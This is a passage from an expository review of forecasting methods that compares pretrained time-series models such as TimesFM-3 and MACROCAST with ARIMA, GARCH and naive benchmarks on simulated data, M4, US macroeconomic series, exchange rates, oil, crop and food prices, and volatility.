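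The differences are largest in the seasonal rows. With at least four years of seasonal ARIMA data, ARIMA's error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's. With two years, TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower, because automatic ARIMA could not fit any seasonal terms. The seasonal naive forecast beat both on the two-year series, with a MASE of 1.03 compared with 1.32 for TimesFM-3 and 2.28 for ARIMA, and it also beat TimesFM-3 on every longer series. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input raised its error in seven of eight seasonal cases.

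On short non-seasonal series, TimesFM-3's advantage comes largely from the difficulty of choosing ARIMA's orders. When the researchers used the true orders and estimated only the weights, ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 cases with ARIMA formulas. Forecasters never know the true orders in practice, so this result explains the gap but doesn't show how to close it.

ARIMA and TimesFM-3 forecast the level equally well when the errors followed GARCH. The expected next value is a linear autoregression in this case, so ARIMA already has the right form. ARIMA's 80% intervals contained 76% of the outcomes, compared with 81% for TimesFM-3's.

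### Breaks, outliers and months without demand

The break in these series was a jump of ten noise standard deviations, 70% of the way through the history. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate method with 48 and 96 months of data, but exponential smoothing was better with 24 and 200. The gains over ARIMA were at most 11%, which fits the earlier result that a model with one difference recovers from a break quickly. TimesFM-3 had a clearer advantage in its intervals, which were about half as wide as the classical ones. Its 80% intervals contained 83–89% of the outcomes, and the classical ones almost all. The break came before the forecast date, so this test does not show that TimesFM-3 can foresee one.

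To test the effect of outliers, the researchers drew new formula weights for every series and gave each past month a 3% chance of being shifted by four to six standard deviations. They left the months to be forecast unchanged. The outliers improved TimesFM-3's accuracy relative to ARIMA's by 14% on seasonal ARIMA data and 10% on the seasonal exponential smoothing data. With at least four years of seasonal ARIMA data, ARIMA was now ahead at only two of the three lengths, by 15% and 5%. On the plain AR(1) series, the outliers changed the relative accuracy by less than 1%. One possible explanation is that outliers mainly harm ARIMA models with several weights to estimate.

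The 22–26% gain on intermittent demand is misleading. These series had no sales in 70% of months, and sales occurred in random months. A forecast of zero every month had a MASE of 0.67–0.72, lower than TimesFM-3's 0.68–0.78. On a scaled version of RMSE, TimesFM-3 scored 0.77–0.81, worse than ARIMA's 0.70–0.77. Replacing TimesFM-3's median with the average of its nine quantiles lowered its score to 0.69–0.76, but forecasting the average of past sales every month did equally well. A network might do better on real demand that depends on past demand.

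### The worst case and longer horizons

A firm with a thousand varied series may care more about avoiding large failures than about small gains in accuracy. Ebrahim and El-Kotory therefore divided each method's error by that of the best method in the same case and looked for the highest ratio.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 |
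| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 |

Most of ARIMA's disadvantage comes from the two-year seasonal series. Without them, its worst ratio falls to 1.62. The comparison also relies on a seasonal naive forecast that uses the correct 12-month period. When the researchers made the classical methods test for seasonality themselves, in a version with random formula weights, the worst ratios of ARIMA and TimesFM-3 were almost equal, at 1.58 and 1.55. The gap narrowed without any improvement in ARIMA. The seasonal naive forecast no longer used the 12-month period on the shortest series, so the best available forecast there was worse.

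The small worst case is also specific to TimesFM-3. The worst ratio was 2.18 for its predecessor, TimesFM-2.5, and ranged from 2.24 to 3.06 for three other pretrained models. One pretrained model's result is therefore weak evidence of how another will perform.

Beyond two years, ARIMA's worst case was better than TimesFM-3's. In forecasts extended to 48 months, leaving out the series whose growth levels off, TimesFM-3's worst ratio over months 25 to 48 was 1.80 and ARIMA's was 1.41. The pretrained models failed badly on some of the omitted series. With 200 months of history, the series had already settled near 200, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by month 48. The two other pretrained models in this test also forecast declines, and the cause is unknown. Over the 48 months, MASE was 8.4 for TimesFM-3, 5.3 and 12.2 for the other two pretrained models, 2.5 for ARIMA, and 1.1 for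 the seasonal naive forecast.

### M4 and recent US data

Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested the models on real data, using 1,000 monthly series sampled from the M4 competition, each with at least 120 months of history. The table shows the competition's OWA score for the 18 test months. A score of 1 means a model was as accurate overall as the seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

| Method | MASE | OWA |
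|---|---|---|
| M4 runner-up (weighted statistical forecasts) | 0.889 | 0.831 |
| ES-RNN (M4 winner) | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 0.916 | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.917 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 (pretrained) | 0.929 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.929 | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.939 | 0.891 |
| Theta | 1.006 | 0.926 |

TimesFM-3's OWA was 3% lower than ARIMA's and less than 1% lower than that of the average of three classical methods. In a test with up to three forecast dates per series, its MASE was 0.914, against 0.923 for ARIMA, a difference that was not significant. With only the last 24 months of each history, TimesFM-3's MASE was 11% lower than ARIMA's, so its advantage on short series holds on real data too.

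Contamination could have helped the pretrained models here. According to Google's documentation, TimesFM-3's training collection excludes the M4 monthly data, but the documentation does not describe the artificial data in that collection. The original Chronos models were trained on the M4 monthly series, except for the final 18 months.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory therefore added a test on months after November 2023, when the documented training data for TimesFM-3 end. They used 101 US macroeconomic series from FRED-MD, gave each method the 240 months ending in December 2024, and forecast January 2025 to June 2026.

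| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 |
| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.439 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.556 | 0.445 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 |

TimesFM-3's mean error was 12% higher than ARIMA's, but the medians were within 4% and the difference was not significant. A few large misses raised the mean. For example, short-term interest rates fell in 2024, and TimesFM-3 extended the fall much too far. All the forecasts start from the same month, so the 101 series cover a single economic period. The researchers used the August 2026 vintage, which contains revisions that were unavailable in December 2024, but this does not obviously favour TimesFM-3 because both models had the same revised history.

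When accuracy is this close, computing time may decide which model to use. On 96-month seasonal series, automatic ARIMA took 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core. TimesFM-3 took 0.025 seconds on a consumer graphics card and 0.047 seconds on an ordinary processor using 12 threads. At these speeds, forecasting a thousand products would take about 40 minutes with ARIMA and less than one minute with TimesFM-3. However, Google's licence for the TimesFM-3 weights forbids commercial use without a separate agreement. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 do not have this restriction.

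### MACROCAST in real time

Carriero and colleagues designed MACROCAST to rule out both contamination and revision bias. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series with trends, seasons, steps, spikes and changing volatility, which took about 28 hours on one graphics card. They then adapted a copy of the model to each monthly vintage. To do this, they fitted standard econometric models to the data published by that month and used those models to simulate new histories. They added randomly rearranged blocks of the published data and trained the copy on the result for about nine minutes. MACROCAST is therefore not strictly a model applied without further training, although they do not tune it separately for each series.

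The test covers 123 US series and forecasts made from August 1999 to December 2024. To limit the effect of early estimates, the researchers measured errors against data published about six months after each target month. The test still involves some hindsight, because they took the transformation applied to each series from later research, and other researchers designed the artificial series long after most of the test period.

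The benchmark is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), refitted to each series every month. The table shows the ratio of each model's RMSE to the benchmark's, taking the median across series.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
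| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |

MACROCAST's median error was 2.9% below the benchmark's one month ahead and 0.5% below it twelve months ahead. By the ceiling formula, it explained about 6% of the variance that the AR(1) left unexplained at one month and 1% at twelve. It beat the benchmark on 86% of series at one month and on about 75% at twelve. Chronos-2 did almost as well, but its training data may include some of the test months.

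The study does not include automatic ARIMA, which is a stronger benchmark than an AR(1). Many growth rates consist of a slow-moving part and month-to-month noise. Suppose each accounts for half of the variance, and 90% of the slow part carries over to the next month. An ARMA(1,1) model then has an error 5% below the AR(1)'s at both one-month and six-month horizons, because it averages out the noise over many past months. A slightly better linear model could therefore achieve a gain as large as MACROCAST's on the typical series.

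The gains differ by type of series:

| Group | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Labour market | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.971 |
| Consumption and inventories | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Housing | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.921 |
| Money and credit | 0.970 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| Prices | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
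| Stock market | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

The stock-market group effectively contains only the S&P 500, because the researchers excluded its other series. No model beat the AR(1) in that group with statistical reliability. Only four of the 19 series in the interest and exchange-rate group are exchange rates, so its ratios are weak evidence about currencies.

Of all the groups, housing starts and permits had the largest gains over the benchmark, but mostly with Chronos-2, whose error was 12% below the benchmark's at one month and 24% below at twelve. The benchmark is probably part of the reason, because the researchers modelled housing in logs without differencing. When an AR(1) is fitted to a slow-moving series with monthly noise, its forecasts return to the long-run average too quickly. The researchers acknowledge that Chronos-2's larger training collection could also have contributed.

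Among five headline series, MACROCAST improved most on the AR(1) for total nonfarm employment, where its error was 25% lower at one month and 10% lower at twelve. Two econometric models that used more information than the AR(1) cut the one-month employment error by 13–15%, so more than half of MACROCAST's gain at that horizon did not require a neural network. For the federal funds rate, MACROCAST's error was 14% lower than the AR(1)'s at one month and 1% lower at twelve. For industrial production, capacity utilisation and unemployment, it was 1–4% lower at one month and about equal to the AR(1)'s at twelve.

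MACROCAST's accuracy relative to the AR(1) varied widely over time, which the averages don't show. Its advantage on employment, unemployment and the federal funds rate was greatest around the recessions of 2001 and especially 2008–09. In the calm years between recessions, the AR(1) was hard to beat. In 2022–23, when the Federal Reserve raised rates steadily, MACROCAST did substantially worse than the AR(1) on the federal funds rate. It also trailed the AR(1) on unemployment from 2022 to 2024.

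These results suggest that a network can help at economic turning points, but two recessions provide little evidence for a general rule. Carriero and colleagues also excluded forecasts for January to June 2020 so that the start of the pandemic would not dominate the squared errors. The results therefore do not show how MACROCAST would have performed in the most extreme months of the period.

### Language models that read the news

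The models above forecast from numbers alone, but a language model with web search can also use news reports, surveys and official statements. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LiveMacroEval, a test in which four language models estimated 16 US indicators every hour until the official figures were released. The estimates covered November 2025 to March 2026. Because the figures were unpublished at the time of each estimate, the models could not have already seen them.

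The main score weights each of the 16 indicators by how strongly surprises in it have moved stock prices. A score of 0 matches the consensus of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg, and 1 is a perfect forecast. GPT-5 tied with the consensus, scoring 0.004. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B scored somewhat below the consensus but above automatic ARIMA, and Qwen3-80B was level with ARIMA.

The ARIMA forecasts were at a large disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues fitted ARIMA once at the start of each window, in the last week of the month being estimated, and kept that forecast fixed until the data were released days or weeks later. The language models could use everything published in the meantime, so their advantage reflects later information more than skill at extrapolating a series.

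The best language models beat the consensus on production and housing, where weekly data such as mortgage applications may have helped. They did worse on consumer spending and inflation, and were close to the consensus on the labour market. Each monthly indicator had only five releases in the five-month test, so one unusual figure can change these rankings. In a later test over July and August 2026, a team of agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.020, compared with −0.080 for the same model working alone. The team's estimates stayed closer to the consensus and departed from it in the right direction more often.

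## Financial and commodity prices

A traded price tends to reflect whatever its own past reveals about its future, so a model fitted to past prices can add little. If a share's price history showed that it would rise from 100 to 105 next month, traders who noticed would buy now and push the price up until the remaining expected rise only compensated them for interest and risk. Most of next month's change would then come from news. This efficient-market argument implies that the last price is close to the best forecast of the level, so neither a neural network nor ARIMA should do much better.

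The argument leaves room for a little predictability. Shares rise on average because investors want payment for risk, and a pattern can persist if it is too weak to be worth trading on. If a model explains 2% of the variance in monthly changes with a standard deviation of 4%, a trader who buys when it forecasts a rise and bets on a fall otherwise gains an average of about 0.45% a month before costs. The monthly result still varies by about 4%, so it would take about 26 years to tell that profit from luck. If a model explained 98% of the variance, as Siami Namin and Siami Namin's result for the S&P 500 implies, the same strategy would earn about 3% a month, or more than 40% a year, with few losing months.

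### Exchange rates and the random walk

In a classic study of currencies, *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) forecast the dollar's rates against the pound, the mark and the yen, and a trade-weighted average of its rates against many currencies. They first estimated each model on monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies had begun to float, to November 1976, and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added one month of data at a time, re-estimating the models and forecasting again, until the data ended in June 1981.

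Meese and Rogoff tested three economic models of exchange rates, a vector autoregression, and six kinds of univariate time-series model, which they tried with and without differencing and seasonal adjustment. None generally had lower errors than a random walk, which forecasts no change. The economic models did no better even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual future values of money supplies, incomes and interest rates, which no forecaster would have had. The forward rate, at which banks agree today to exchange currencies on a later date, did not beat the random walk either.

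Short samples explain part of this. The univariate model that Meese and Rogoff report in detail estimated about 12 weights from only 45 months of data for its first forecasts. By the regression rule used earlier for single-series networks, that raises the squared error by about 60%, so the model would have forecast worse than a random walk even if exchange rates followed a modest pattern. The test period of about 55 months was also too short to detect a small gain.

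Later economists have defended the economic models more successfully as explanations than as forecasts. Engel, Mark and West, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, found that forecasts improve when researchers look at long horizons and estimate a model on many countries together, which reduces estimation error. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, report that a standard model now fits the dollar's movements against other major currencies well. The fit was poor from the 1970s to the early 1990s, the period of Meese and Rogoff's data, and Engel and Wu credit the improvement to better monetary policy. But this is a fit to known data, and a model that explains March's exchange rate by March's interest rates can forecast it only if someone can forecast those interest rates.

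### The averaging trap

For the three individual currencies, Meese and Rogoff used the rate on a single day of each month. They avoided monthly averages because averaging makes even a random walk look predictable. Many published monthly prices, including the standard series for crude oil, are averages of daily prices.

If a price stands at 100 until the middle of March, then jumps to 110 and stays there, its monthly averages for February, March and April are 100, 105 and 110. The single jump makes the monthly series rise twice, so a model could correctly forecast April's rise from March's.

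Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, described this effect for random walks in general. A price step on day $i$ of a month with $n$ trading days affects only the days from $i$ onward. It therefore contributes a share $(n+1-i)/n$ of its size to this month's change in the average and the remaining $(i-1)/n$ to next month's. Adding up these shares for independent daily steps of equal variance gives the correlation between neighbouring changes:

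$$\rho = \frac{n^2 - 1}{2(2n^2 + 1)}$$

With 21 trading days in a month, $\rho$ is 0.249, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of days grows. Changes two or more months apart are uncorrelated, so the monthly averages follow an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with $\theta_1 = 0.27$.

The table applies this to forecasting next month's average of an index at 2,000. The index follows a daily random walk, and its change from one month-end to the next has a standard deviation of 80 points. The last column gives the share of months in which a forecast correctly predicts whether next month's average will be above or below this month's.

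| Forecast | RMSE in points | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| This month's average | 65.4 | – |
| ARIMA(0,1,1) on monthly averages | 63.2 | 58% |
| Last daily price | 47.8 | 74% |

ARIMA appears modestly successful even though no future price in this example is predictable. Its error is 3.4% lower than that of the usual naive forecast, and it gets the direction right in 58% of months. But the model is only roughly estimating the price at the end of the month, which the forecaster could have looked up. ARIMA's error is 32% higher than that of a forecast using the last daily price. A network trained on the same averages could learn the same rule.

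A first-order autoregression fitted to monthly changes captures nearly all of this correlation, which makes it a safer benchmark than last month's average. In the MACROCAST study, no model reliably beat it on the S&P 500.

This problem matters mainly at short horizons. Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020), in *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, derive the ratio of the squared error from using the last daily price as the forecast to that from using the last monthly average. For a random walk, the ratio is 0.54 at one month, 0.88 at three and 0.97 at twelve. The last daily price has the same absolute advantage at every horizon, but that advantage shrinks relative to the total error as unpredictable price changes accumulate.

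Exchange-rate studies have often compared their models with a lenient benchmark. McCarthy and Snudden (2025), in *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates*, surveyed 37 papers that forecast monthly, quarterly or annual averages, and all of them used the previous average as the naive forecast. One was Meese and Rogoff's study, which used averages for the trade-weighted dollar and found that its models failed to beat even this benchmark for that series.

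McCarthy and Snudden then ran the comparison with both benchmarks for 83 countries, forecasting monthly averages from January 2004 to September 2022 with the data available at the time. For ordinary exchange rates against the dollar, simple models that used daily or end-of-month rates beat last month's average almost everywhere but rarely beat the stricter benchmark, the last daily rate. Meese and Rogoff's conclusion therefore still holds for the rates that people trade. For trade-weighted rates, the models beat the stricter benchmark in up to half of the countries. Forecasts of real rates, which adjust for differences in consumer prices, also improved on it. One likely reason is that nobody can buy or sell a consumer price index, so trading does not remove its predictable movements. The 83 countries also include many with fixed or managed currencies.

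### Storage, harvests and futures prices

Unlike currencies, commodities have to be stored, which allows some predictable price movement. Suppose corn costs $4.00 a bushel at the October harvest, and storage and interest cost 4 cents a month. The price can then rise to about $4.40 by August without making it profitable to buy and store corn. If traders expected $4.80, firms would buy and store corn in October, raising the October price until the gap shrank to about 40 cents.

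Storage does not limit predictable price falls in the same way. If a drought pushes corn to $7.00 and everyone expects the next harvest to return it to $5.00, nobody can bring next year's corn to market today, so the fall stays predictable. For perishable goods, predictable rises can persist too, because nobody can store a glut of cucumbers until next month. In markets with few buyers and sellers, trading on a forecast may cost more than it earns.

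The naive forecast is too easy a benchmark in these cases. In the drought example, it misses by $2.00. A model that has learned that spikes fade would beat it easily, but the futures price, which traders agree on today for corn they will buy after the harvest, would already be near $5.00. A futures price includes a payment for risk, so it isn't a pure forecast, but it is free, up to date and based on more than past prices. For a commodity with an active futures market, it is the fairer benchmark when the horizon is long enough for a harvest to come in or stocks to be rebuilt.

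### Oil prices against the last daily price

Oil forecasters once reported large gains over the no-change forecast. In *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, Baumeister and Kilian found squared errors up to 25% lower at one month and 24% lower at three months than those of a no-change forecast built from monthly averages. These gains contrasted sharply with the results for other asset prices.

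Benmoussa and colleagues repeated this kind of test for West Texas Intermediate, the main US crude, on forecasts from 1992 to 2018. They adjusted prices for inflation, used only the data available at each date, and always predicted the monthly average price. The table divides each mean squared error by that of a forecast that repeats last month's average, so the 0.61 in the second row corresponds to an RMSE 22% lower. ARMA(1,1) is an ARIMA model with one autoregressive term, one lagged error term and no differencing.

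| Forecast | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last daily price, if prices were a random walk | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Last daily price, actual | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| ARMA(1,1) on monthly averages | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| ARMA(1,1) on end-of-month prices | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Futures prices on the last day | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

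The first two rows are close, so oil behaved much like a random walk. At one month, the ARMA model fitted to averages had a squared error 8% lower than the usual benchmark's, but averaging alone would produce a reduction of about 7%, so it accounts for almost all of the model's apparent skill at that horizon. Fitting the same model to end-of-month prices cut its one-month squared error from 0.92 to 0.57, a larger gain than most new forecasting methods offer.

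Only the futures forecasts were significantly more accurate than the last daily price, and only at 12 and 24 months, where their RMSE was about 6% and 10% lower. The ARMA model on end-of-month prices also did slightly better than the last daily price, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the single-variable models, the researchers reported results for whichever number of lags forecast best, which makes those models look more accurate.

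Ellwanger and Snudden (2023), in *Forecasts of the real price of oil revisited*, found that at one month ahead, every existing forecast that had beaten the monthly average did worse than the end-of-month price. Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden (2025), in *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, replicated Baumeister and Kilian's work with the end-of-month price as the benchmark and found no consistently significant gains from models at short horizons. Only futures prices consistently beat the benchmark, and only at longer horizons.

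Models can also use daily prices. In *Seize the Last Day*, Snudden proposes fitting models to end-of-month prices and using their forecasts for the monthly average, and reports accuracy close to that of models built from all the daily data. In *Carpe diem*, Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2026) used daily prices in models of the monthly average and forecast more accurately than the end-of-month price at short horizons, which they describe as a first for oil. In some cases their models almost halved the error of existing specifications. Much of that reduction probably comes from no longer forecasting from past monthly averages, since on a random walk, using the last daily price instead would by itself nearly halve the squared error.

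The 2020 comparison includes no neural network, but one trained on monthly averages would face the same problem. To show that it had learned something about oil prices, its forecasts would have to beat the last daily price at a one-month horizon and the futures price at a twelve-month horizon.

### Seventeen models on four US crops

A larger comparison, *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), includes neural networks. It tests 17 models on the monthly prices that US farmers received for corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton, using US Department of Agriculture (USDA) data for 1997 to 2025. The tests cover 16 marketing years per crop, for a total of 64 test splits. Each model had at least ten years of training data and forecast all 12 months of the next marketing year. The models that needed tuning also had two validation years. The five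 pretrained models received only the price history.

| Rank | Model | Average absolute error ($) | Compared with naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-MoE (pretrained) | 0.693 | −10.6% |
| 2 | Chronos (pretrained) | 0.734 | −5.3% |
| 3 | Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.736 | −5.0% |
| 4 | TimesFM 2.5 (pretrained) | 0.736 | −5.0% |
| 5 | Moirai-2 (pretrained) | 0.751 | −3.1% |
| 6 | Naive | 0.775 | – |
| 7 | Random forest | 0.793 | +2.3% |
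| 9 | Seasonal ARIMA | 0.859 | +10.8% |
| 10 | LSTM | 0.893 | +15.2% |
| 11 | N-BEATS | 0.894 | +15.4% |
| 14 | Seasonal naive | 0.973 | +25.5% |
| 16 | DeepAR | 1.267 | +63.5% |

All five pretrained models beat the naive forecast, but none of the models fitted to the crop's own prices did. The LSTM, N-BEATS and DeepAR were trained on this single series, although N-BEATS and DeepAR were designed to learn from many series, so their poor results match the earlier evidence on short histories. Seasonal ARIMA may have done poorly because of its setup. According to their list of settings, Wang and Zhang used the AIC to choose the amount of differencing along with the other orders, but the AIC is unsuitable for choosing differencing.

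The lead over the naive forecast is less certain than the ranking suggests. Wang and Zhang count 49 significant wins for the five pretrained models in 60 pairwise tests, but none of the five beat the naive forecast at the 5% level. Time-MoE and Chronos-2 beat it only at the 10% level. The errors are also averaged in dollars, so cotton, which is priced per pound, gets about 4% of the weight and soybeans get 40%. Time-MoE's lead came mostly from wheat, where its error was 19% below the naive forecast's. On cotton, the seasonal naive forecast was the most accurate of the 17 methods.

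The averaging trap applies to this study because the target is an average of the month's sales and the naive forecast repeats the last monthly figure, but its effect over a 12-month horizon should be small. If daily prices followed a random walk, a model given only monthly averages could reduce its average absolute error by about 0.5% by exploiting the correlation that averaging creates, far less than the leads of 3–11%. Using the last daily price would reduce the error by about 3.5%, which exceeds Moirai-2's lead and is about two thirds of the leads of the models ranked second to fourth. The effect would be larger if many farmers sold at prices agreed months earlier, because the monthly figure would then lag further behind the market.

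Contamination is harder to rule out, because Wang and Zhang estimate that Time-MoE's training data ran to about mid-2024, by which time 60 of the 64 test years had ended. They therefore tested the models on 400 artificial price series as well. Three pretrained models ranked highest, which is some evidence of real skill, but exponential smoothing was only 1.5% behind the best. Time-MoE came seventh, behind exponential smoothing and seasonal ARIMA. The artificial series combine a smooth trend, a regular season and noise, which makes them more predictable than real markets, so the results do not show how well the models would forecast traded prices.

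Wang and Zhang's other test compares the models with a fairer benchmark, the USDA's forecasts of each crop's average price over the marketing year. The USDA makes these forecasts by adding the usual gap between local and futures prices to the current futures price. The table shows each model's average absolute error divided by the USDA's, over the seven marketing years from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020.

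| Model | Corn | Soybeans | Wheat | Cotton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-MoE | 0.82 | 1.18 | 0.45 | 2.15 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 2.99 |
| Naive | 1.44 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 3.19 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 1.65 | 1.71 | 0.76 | 2.91 |
| LSTM | 1.65 | 1.63 | 0.55 | 2.39 |

The claim that pretrained models beat the USDA on three of four crops depends on picking the best model for each crop after seeing the results. Across the five pretrained models and four crops, they beat it in 8 of 20 cases, five of them for wheat. Fourteen of the 17 models beat the USDA on wheat, including the naive forecast, which suggests a weak USDA forecast in those years more than a pattern that only networks can find. Wang and Zhang also think errors in the USDA's adjustment for local prices are the more likely explanation. For cotton, the futures-based forecast had less than half the error of any model. With seven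 years per crop, one unusual harvest could change most of these ratios.

### Daily retail prices in Bangladesh

Retail food prices should be more predictable than traded prices, because shoppers cannot buy foods such as cucumbers and resell them a month later. *A Benchmark of Classical and Deep Learning Models* (Muhammad, Farzana and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of retail food prices using 1,779 daily observations of five foods in Bangladesh from July 2020 to June 2025. Because the data are daily and the forecast horizon is 14 days, the results are only indirect evidence about monthly forecasting. Each network used the latest 90 days as input. The best-performing network was a bidirectional LSTM, which processes those days both forwards and backwards.

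| Food | Naive: absolute error | LSTM: absolute error | Naive: RMSE | LSTM: RMSE | Lowest absolute error | Lowest RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garlic | 4.66 | 5.34 | 8.04 | 7.01 | Naive | LSTM |
| Chickpea | 0.71 | 1.91 | 1.99 | 2.62 | Naive | Naive |
| Green chilli | 3.95 | 7.07 | 6.06 | 9.38 | Naive | Naive |
| Cucumber | 9.77 | 9.61 | 14.83 | 13.39 | Seasonal ARIMA | Transformer |
| Sweet pumpkin | 1.25 | 2.66 | 1.97 | 3.09 | Naive | Naive |

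The errors are in taka per kilogram. The most accurate model depends on the food and, for garlic and cucumber, on the error measure. These prices stay fixed for days or weeks and then jump. The naive forecast is exactly right while the price is unchanged, whereas a network is usually slightly wrong every day, so absolute error favours the naive forecast. RMSE depends mainly on the errors at the jumps, and for garlic the LSTM's RMSE was 13% lower than the naive forecast's.

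The LSTM's squared errors were significantly lower than the naive forecast's for garlic and cucumber. However, the 75 test forecasts overlap and cover only about six separate fortnights in a single spring, and each network was trained from only one random start. The transformer had higher average absolute errors on all five foods when it also received a learned representation of the date, and its error on garlic was two and a half times as high. Muhammad and colleagues suggest that, for green chilli, the date let the network fit cycles that were only noise.

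The figures for seasonal ARIMA are harder to interpret. Its average error on garlic was 15.28 taka, more than three times the naive forecast's, although a model with one difference should stay close to the naive forecast on such a series. Dividing its absolute error by its percentage error implies a typical garlic price of about 157 taka, while the same calculation gives 118 for the naive forecast and 115 for the LSTM. The ARIMA forecasts may therefore have covered different days, when garlic was more expensive. If so, the benchmark can be used to compare the networks with the naive forecast but not with ARIMA.

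## Forecasting the variance and the range of outcomes

Trading removes patterns in the direction of price movements, but patterns in their size can persist because a trader who expects a turbulent month still does not know whether to buy or sell. A model that cannot improve on the naive forecast of an index may therefore still forecast how far the index is likely to move.

The standard model of changing variance is GARCH (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity). *From Deep Filtering to Deep Econometrics* (Stok and Bilokon, 2023) traces it to Engle's 1982 model of the volatility of UK inflation and Bollerslev's 1986 extension.

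### ARIMA with GARCH errors

This model has two equations. The first is the usual ARIMA equation for the next value, and the second forecasts the variance of its error:

$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha\varepsilon_t^2 + \beta\sigma_t^2$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the latest error and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance the model had forecast for that month. The version with one lag of each is GARCH(1,1).

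In one of their artificial processes, Ebrahim and El-Kotory set $\omega = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.85$. The long-run variance is then $0.1/(1 - 0.95) = 2$. Suppose the variance stands at 2 and the latest error is 4.24, or three standard deviations, so that its square is 18. Next month's variance is

$$0.1 + 0.1 \times 18 + 0.85 \times 2 = 3.6$$

After the series rises from 100 to 104.24, the standard deviation for the next month rises from 1.41 to 1.90, and the 80% interval widens from ±1.8 to ±2.4. The point forecast is the same as it would be with constant variance. On average, 0.6 of any deviation from the mean of 100 carries into the next month, so the forecast is $100 + 0.6 \times 4.24 = 102.5$. The extra variance then shrinks by 5% a month, so it takes about 14 months to halve.

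An ARIMA model with constant variance would keep the interval at ±1.8, which would contain only 66% of outcomes in the month after the shock. In the simulation, ARIMA's intervals contained 76% of outcomes on average.

GARCH(1,1) squares the errors, so it treats rises and falls alike. Stock volatility tends to increase more after falls than after rises. A network could learn this asymmetry from data, but the GJR-GARCH variant captures it with one extra weight for negative errors.

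### Monthly clustering and realised volatility

Volatility clusters less in monthly returns than in daily ones, because much of a shock to the variance fades within a month. If the weights above applied to trading days, only 34% of the extra variance would remain after 21 days. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, reports similar decay in 40 US stocks. The average correlation between the variances of two days falls from 0.60 when they are one trading day apart to 0.10 when they are 22 apart.

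A monthly return is also a poor measure of how volatile the month was. If an index rises by 1% and falls by 1% on alternate days for 20 trading days, its monthly return is zero. Realised volatility avoids this problem by adding up the squared daily returns $r_i$ within the month:

$$RV = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of trading days. In the example it is $\sqrt{20} \times 1\% = 4.5\%$. If daily returns follow a bell curve with constant variance, the sum of 21 squared returns typically misses the month's true variance by 31%, compared with 141% for the squared monthly return.

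Researchers can forecast realised volatility directly, with ARIMA or a network, as they would any other monthly series. The method needs daily prices, so they cannot use it for unemployment or for product sales that a firm records only once a month.

### Networks on monthly S&P 500 volatility

*Realized Volatility Forecasting with Neural Networks* (Bucci, 2019) has the strongest result for networks on monthly data. The data are the logs of S&P 500 realised volatility for the 815 months from February 1950 to December 2017, with the last 245 kept for testing. The main benchmark is ARFIMA, a version of ARIMA in which the effects of shocks fade very slowly. Some models also received financial predictors, such as the stock market return and the gap between yields on risky and safe bonds. NARX is a feed-forward network that takes past values of the series as extra inputs. The table shows mean squared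 errors.

| Model | One month ahead | Five months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARFIMA | 0.205 | 0.219 |
| ARFIMA with predictors | 0.167 | 0.185 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.130 | 0.176 |
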